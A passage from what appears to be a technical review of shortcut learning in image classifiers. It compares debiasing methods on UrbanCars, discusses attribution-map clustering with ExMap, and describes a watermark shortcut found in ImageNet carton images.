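| Just Train Twice, errors after 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| DFR with background labels | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR with object labels | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
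| Group DRO with object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Every method in the table that targeted one cue increased the model's reliance on the other. Group DRO with background labels cut the accuracy drop for mismatched backgrounds from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop for mismatched objects rose from 11.2 to 26.9. On a dataset with labels only for the background, the same result would look like a success. This problem could go unnoticed on Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers score almost every method on one labeled cue.

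All the other methods still improved on ERM for images where neither cue matched. ERM's accuracy on these images was only 28.4% (97.6 − 69.2), while Just Train Twice, with errors collected after one epoch, reached 55.8%.

### Why one search finds only one cue

The two rows for Just Train Twice differ because the network learned the cues at different times. After the first epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After the second, both figures were about 71%. The early errors therefore came mainly from mismatched backgrounds, while later errors included more mismatched objects. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with EIIL, the method that EVaLS uses to form its environments.

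Suppose a network classifies only by background. Its errors are the 5% of images whose background doesn't match the car. Because the two cues are independent, the object still matches the car in 95% of those errors, the same share as in the whole dataset. Someone reading the error set would clearly see the background shortcut but find no hint of the object.

Collecting errors at several epochs would help, since each set might point to a different cue. Repeating the search after each repair should also help, because a network that has stopped using the background may rely more on the object, as in the Group DRO results, and the object should then be easier to find.

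Testing one cue at a time can also understate a model's reliance on shortcuts. The ERM network's accuracy drops for each cue alone add up to 26.5 points, but its accuracy drops by 69.2 points when both cues are mismatched. When only one cue is mismatched, the other often still leads the network to the right answer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) proposes separating these cases by comparing each UrbanCars image with a version that has a new background, a version without the co-occurring object, and a version with both changes. The car's position and size stay the same in every version.

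Adding a second cue can also weaken a model's reliance on the first. In *MiMu* (2025), a network trained on images with a background cue did worse on test images than one trained on images with a watermark cue. A network trained with both cues usually fell in between, so adding the watermark reduced reliance on the background. The shortcuts a model learns depend partly on what else is in the data, so a finding about one dataset may not hold after someone adds or removes images.

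### Clustered maps and two cues

In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) tested whether clusters of attribution maps can help with both cues at once. They clustered the maps much as SpRAy does, combined the clusters with the class labels to form pseudo-groups, and used these groups in DFR. On UrbanCars, the accuracy drop fell from 8.2 points to 5.9 for mismatched backgrounds, from 14.2 to 9.9 for mismatched objects, and from 69.0 to 30.7 when both were mismatched. Clustering the network's activations instead gave drops of 7.0, 15.4 and 63.4.

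So the maps seem to contain information about both cues, and using them didn't strengthen the model's reliance on either. However, the dataset favoured this method, which clustered and retrained on validation images, because the UrbanCars validation set is balanced across all eight groups. A random portion of the training data would contain very few images in which both cues were mismatched. Clustering activations gave a poor result, which suggests that this balance doesn't explain the whole gain.

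The experiment measures repair, which did not require anyone to look at the clusters and name the cues. Delzer and Bender's difficulties with automatic clustering give reason to doubt that the pseudo-groups would always make sense to a person.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, apparently the name of a factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. A standard ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those validation images correctly, compared with 76% over all classes, and its attribution maps highlighted the watermark in training images.

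To confirm the shortcut, the team overlaid a transparent watermark with different wording on every validation image. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The presence of a watermark seemed to matter more than its wording. Across all the models they tested, including some trained on billions of images from the web, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

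This is good evidence that a popular dataset can contain a strong shortcut that people overlook for years, and that low accuracy in one class can be a clue. It also shows that repairing one shortcut can interfere with the search for another. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but left the watermark visible or made it stand out more. With this training, adding a watermark raised carton accuracy by 36 percentage points, compared with 30 without it. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three images.
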